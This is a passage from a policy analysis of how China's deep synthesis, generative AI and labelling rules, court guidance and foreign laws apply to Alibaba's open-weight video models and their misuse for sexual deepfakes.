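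Kamachee and colleagues reject the main objection to asking more of Alibaba, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. According to this argument, capable models are already on people's hard drives, so a careful developer would only send users to a careless one. But many of the people who make this imagery are teenagers with little technical skill, and small obstacles can put them off. The researchers compare this effect with online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though determined users could still find pirated copies.

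The comparison with film piracy supports action by search engines and hosting platforms better than it supports safeguards inside a new model. Removing a link makes something harder to find, but Wan 2.2 would still be available after the release of a safer Wan 4. Also, a person who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague has no legal substitute and may keep looking or give up. The argument about teenagers is stronger because they rely on whatever is easiest.

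How much a new safeguard achieves also depends on how much better the new model is than older ones. If it is barely better, abusers lose little by staying with the older models. If it is much better, safeguards limit them to less convincing tools. By their own account, Alibaba's researchers gave the public something it could not already download with each release, which weakens the objection that abusers can simply use older models. The HumanAIGC team wrote in 2025 that open methods for replacing a person in a video were scarce. A year later, Wang and colleagues wrote that open developers had not yet matched closed platforms at character animation, and presented their model as the remedy.

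The benefits of open release come from the same improvement. Small studios and academics get tools that only a few large companies would otherwise have, and safety researchers can examine a model's weights directly, which the methods for spotting abusive adapters require. Kamachee and colleagues accept these benefits and do not think open models do more harm than good overall. They regard powerful open models as probably inevitable. They also point out that consensual and non-consensual sexual imagery require almost the same abilities, so removing those abilities would also restrict what consenting adults can make.

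Keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety either. During a wave of misuse in January 2026, xAI's hosted service Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour. xAI could have filtered the requests, but its controls were too weak.

The case for openness is therefore a good argument against banning open weights, but a weaker one against better filtering, tests under fine-tuning or a few months of hosted use before release. Alibaba could do all three and still publish the model. These steps would delay the release and make the model somewhat less capable, and they might drive users away, as Stability AI found with version 2.0.

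Being careful can put a developer at a disadvantage in the market, so Kamachee and colleagues look to regulation and liability to offset this. They cite an Arkansas law of April 2025 that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". A developer facing such a suit would need to produce records of what it filtered and tested, and Alibaba has published hardly any for Wan.

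## What do China's rules require, and do they reach open models?

Alibaba's consumer apps in China must have many of the safeguards that its open models lack. China's main rules on synthetic media took effect on January 10, 2023, ten months before Animate Anyone appeared. The rules were written for services where a company runs the model and can see what people do with it, which is not the case with open weights.

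### The deep synthesis provisions

Chinese law uses the term deep synthesis for technology that generates or edits text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Deep Synthesis in Internet Information Services* (2022) distinguish between service providers, who offer deep synthesis to others, technical supporters, who help providers do so, and users, who make or spread material with the service (Article 23). Providers carry most of the duties.

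Providers must verify a user's identity, for example with a phone number or identity card, before letting that user publish anything (Article 9). They must also review users' inputs and the model's outputs, by machine or by hand, and keep logs (Article 10). If they find illegal or harmful material, they must report it and take action against the user, such as closing the account.

Article 14 requires a company that offers face or voice editing to prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain their separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use. The company does not have to check that the user did so. Someone who wants to animate an ex-partner's photograph can ignore the prompt, so the protection depends on the company's review and the user's fear of getting caught.

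Providers must add a mark that does not interfere with normal use (Article 16) and a conspicuous label wherever the result might mislead the public (Article 17). The services that need the label include face manipulation and pose manipulation, which describe EMO and Animate Anyone fairly well. Nobody may remove or hide the marks (Article 18).

A company that provides models, templates or other tools for generating or editing faces or voices must also arrange a security assessment (Article 15). Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilize people must file their algorithms with the regulator and display the filing number (Article 19), and technical supporters must file too.

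No known filing uses the name Animate Anyone, EMO or Wan. This is weak evidence of a breach, because a company can register an algorithm under a technical title rather than the product's name. The app that offered EMO to the public probably needed a filing, though a research demo probably would not have.

The provisions refer to the penalties in other laws and set no fines of their own (Article 22). The authorities can also order a risky service to stop registering users or suspend other functions (Article 21).

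English versions of the rules differ on two points that matter for open models. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* extends the content review duty to technical supporters, but the official Chinese text places it only on providers. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) omits the words in Article 2 that limit the rules to services within China.

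### The generative AI and labelling measures

A second set of rules, the interim measures on generative AI, took effect on August 15, 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* (2023). They cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China, a phrase that DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes as very broad. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Animate Anyone seems to fit the exemption, since outsiders could not run it. EMO presumably lost the exemption when Alibaba added it to an app.

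These measures also count a company as a provider if it offers its model through a programming interface (Article 22), but the definition does not mention published weights.

The Cyberspace Administration's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Content* (2025), in force since September 1, 2025, describe the required labels in more detail. Visible labels are those people can plainly notice, and hidden labels are in the file's data (Article 3). A video needs a visible label on its opening frame and near the player (Article 4). Its metadata must record that the content is synthetic, who provided it and a reference number (Article 5).

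Video-sharing platforms have to check for these labels (Article 6). If the metadata contains one, the platform tells viewers that the video is synthetic. If the only evidence is the uploader's declaration, the platform describes the video as possibly synthetic. If it has found other traces of AI, it describes the video as suspected of being synthetic.

Under a large exception in Article 9, a provider may supply a video without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The hidden label should remain, but re-encoding a video on upload can strip its metadata, as Bhatia (2026) points out in *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test*, written for a company that sells deepfake detection. A record that links the video to a verified account probably deters someone with bad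 intentions more than either label does.

The labelling measures apply to the service providers covered by the earlier rules (Article 2). They do not clearly require the publisher of a model's weights to build in a label.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against misuse of AI in April 2026. Its July report, *First Phase of the Campaign Against AI Misuse* (2026), records action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. The regulator also had nine open-source datasets taken down, so it does act against downloadable files, but the report does not mention model weights. According to the report, Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking and its matching of known material.

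By September, the regulator had removed another 5.61 million items and penalized about 49,000 accounts, according to *Second Phase of the Campaign Against AI Misuse* (2026). Some of the accounts had used face swaps to put public figures into vulgar dances and kissing scenes, then made money from the clips. The report lists Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its Qwen app among the platforms that cooperated. Neither report names Alibaba as an offender.

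These totals show that the regulator is active, but they also include fake news, violent cartoons and spam, so they don't measure how often it acts on sexual deepfakes of private individuals. Merits & Tree's January newsletter, *AI Monthly* (2026), lists the appeal hearing in China's first criminal case against an AI service provider over sexual content, but that case concerned a chatbot app.

Victims can also go to court. The Guangzhou Internet Court has heard about 700 cases of AI face theft in three years, according to figures Bhatia cites from the news site Rest of World.

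On September 7, 2026, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued its first general guidance for judges on AI disputes. The *Opinion on AI Disputes* (2026) supports claims against anyone who uses AI to make a recognizable likeness of a person without consent and then uses or publishes it (Article 4). A provider is liable if its system produces something that violates a person's rights and it fails to act after that person notifies it (Article 7). The notice must include initial evidence and the person's real identity. Victims of sexual face-swap rumours can ask for an injunction when waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair (Xinhua, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, 2026).

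The court expects less prevention than the regulator does. Zhou Jiahai, head of its research office, said in CCTV News' *Who is liable when AI content infringes rights?* (2026) that the law cannot require providers to predict, check and block every infringing result in advance. A victim may therefore have to find the video before the provider owes her anything. But if a company ignores obvious infringement, judges may hold it liable without any notice, according to People's Court Daily's *Technology is no exemption from liability* (2026).

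### One photograph, two users

Suppose a user in Shanghai uploads a stranger's photograph to an Alibaba app and asks for a sexual video. Alibaba has to know who the user is, prompt them to get the stranger's consent, and check both the photograph and the video. If these steps fail to stop the video, the stranger can notify Alibaba, sue the user and seek an injunction. The regulator can act against the company, and the police can pursue the user if the conduct is an offence.

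A second user, in Arkansas, does the same thing with a downloaded copy of Wan. No company checks the photograph, keeps a log or adds a label, and Alibaba never learns that the video exists. The stranger could try to sue in China, but would first have to find out who made the video, and would then need an American court to enforce any judgment.

A third case, between the other two, would be a Chinese start-up that downloaded Wan, built an app on it and offered the app to the public in China.

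| Duty under the deep synthesis provisions | Alibaba's own app in China | Start-up's app in China, built on Wan | Wan on a home computer in Arkansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the user (Art. 9) | Alibaba | Start-up | Nobody |
| Review uploads and results (Art. 10) | Alibaba | Start-up | Nobody |
| Prompt the user to get consent (Art. 14) | Alibaba | Start-up, perhaps Alibaba | Nobody |
| Security assessment (Art. 15) | Alibaba | Start-up, perhaps Alibaba | Nobody |
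| Mark the video (Arts. 16 and 17) | Alibaba | Start-up | Nobody |
| File the algorithm (Art. 19) | Alibaba | Start-up, perhaps Alibaba | Nobody |

Whether the provisions apply to Alibaba in this case depends on whether it is the start-up's technical supporter. They define a technical supporter as an organization or person that provides technical support for a deep synthesis service, but don't specify whether publishing a model is enough. A broad reading would count publication as support, while a narrower one would require a contract or actual help. Article 15 mentions companies that provide "models", which favours the broader reading, but the article applies only to providers and technical supporters, so it doesn't settle who counts as one.

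Even under the broader reading, Alibaba would only have to assess the model, file the algorithm, manage its training data and arrange for the consent prompt. The rules would not require it to test how easily people can fine-tune Wan to produce sexual material. The regulator may have more influence in practice than these definitions suggest, because Alibaba is a Chinese company and distributes Wan through ModelScope.

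### Can victims hold the publisher liable?

The Supreme People's Court tells judges to consider the differences between open and closed models when they divide responsibility (Article 2). Under a separate clause, which Huxiu's *How should open-source AI disclose its risks?* (2026) quotes in full, judges should give open-source developers "appropriate" exemption from liability after considering the licence, its restrictions, and the developer's safety measures and disclosures. A developer may escape liability altogether if it gives away some of the code modules needed to build AI software and publicly explains their functions and risks.

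The court's drafters reason that developers of free open-source software earn nothing from licensing and usually cannot control what others do with their code (An, *Top court clarifies rules for AI intellectual property cases*, 2026). This reasoning is less persuasive for Alibaba's choices before it released Wan.

It is uncertain whether the exemption covers Wan. A complete trained model is more than "some code modules", and the clause appears in the Opinion's section on intellectual property, although its wording is not limited to copyright or patents. The requirement to explain the risks may be a bigger problem. You Yunting, the lawyer who wrote the Huxiu article, examined the licences of several Chinese models and doubts that the one for Alibaba's language model Qwen3.8-27B is enough. That licence, Apache 2.0, contains disclaimers but does not mention dangers such as deepfakes.

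Wan has the same licence, and Wan 2.1's model card bans harmful uses without explaining how the model could hurt people. If You is right, Alibaba could fix this with a page of warnings, though that would help the company legally more than it would help the people in the photographs.

Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University, is more positive about the clause. In Sun's *How much room for error does open-source innovation have?* (2026), Zhao said it gives publishers a clear way to avoid liability when other people abuse their projects, and that judges will still ask whether the publishers took reasonable care. Losing the exemption would not automatically make Alibaba liable. Unless another law provides otherwise, a victim has to show that the company was at fault (Article 3 of the Opinion).

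Scholars disagree over whether AI providers should be liable only for proven fault, for presumed fault or without any fault, according to Xu Wei's *On Damages for Infringement by Generative AI Providers* (2026). Xu thinks developers of base models and companies that run applications may need different treatment. Xu also would not make providers pay for harm caused by the later spread of generated content, which could be most of the harm to the victim of a sexual deepfake.

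Bhatia notes that the Opinion guides judges but lacks the binding force of a formal judicial interpretation. China has no general AI law that could settle the question, though in July 2026 its main economic planning agency called for faster work on one, according to Merits & Tree's July issue of *AI Monthly* (2026).

### Laws where people use the models

American law poses a greater risk to the user in Arkansas. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI forgeries. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against those that don't. The act places no equivalent duty on developers, and an adapter is not an image, so the 48-hour rule does not clearly cover the models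 that people re-uploaded to Hugging Face.

Arkansas's Act 827, the state law that Kamachee and colleagues cite, targets developers. A case against Alibaba could depend on whether one sentence about filtering training data describes "reasonable safeguards". The state's attorney general would also have to show that the video came from Wan and persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over a Chinese company.

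In the European Union, the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Bhatia. Providers of AI systems must make synthetic output machine-detectable, and people who use the systems to make deepfakes must disclose that they did. But a label does little for someone shown in a fake sexual video. In 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament negotiated changes to the act, including a ban on undressing tools. They reached a provisional deal on the wider package that spring, according to the May issue of Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026). The act's existing bans cover putting a system on the market as well as using it, and they apply to open-source systems too. A ban written the same way could therefore apply to developers, though Alibaba could argue that a general video model is not an undressing tool.

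Britain has gone further in restricting users. Since February 2026 it has been a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. In January 2026 the government announced plans to criminalize supplying tools that digitally undress people, which would target developers and sellers. Such a law would be much easier to apply to an app sold for undressing people than to Wan.
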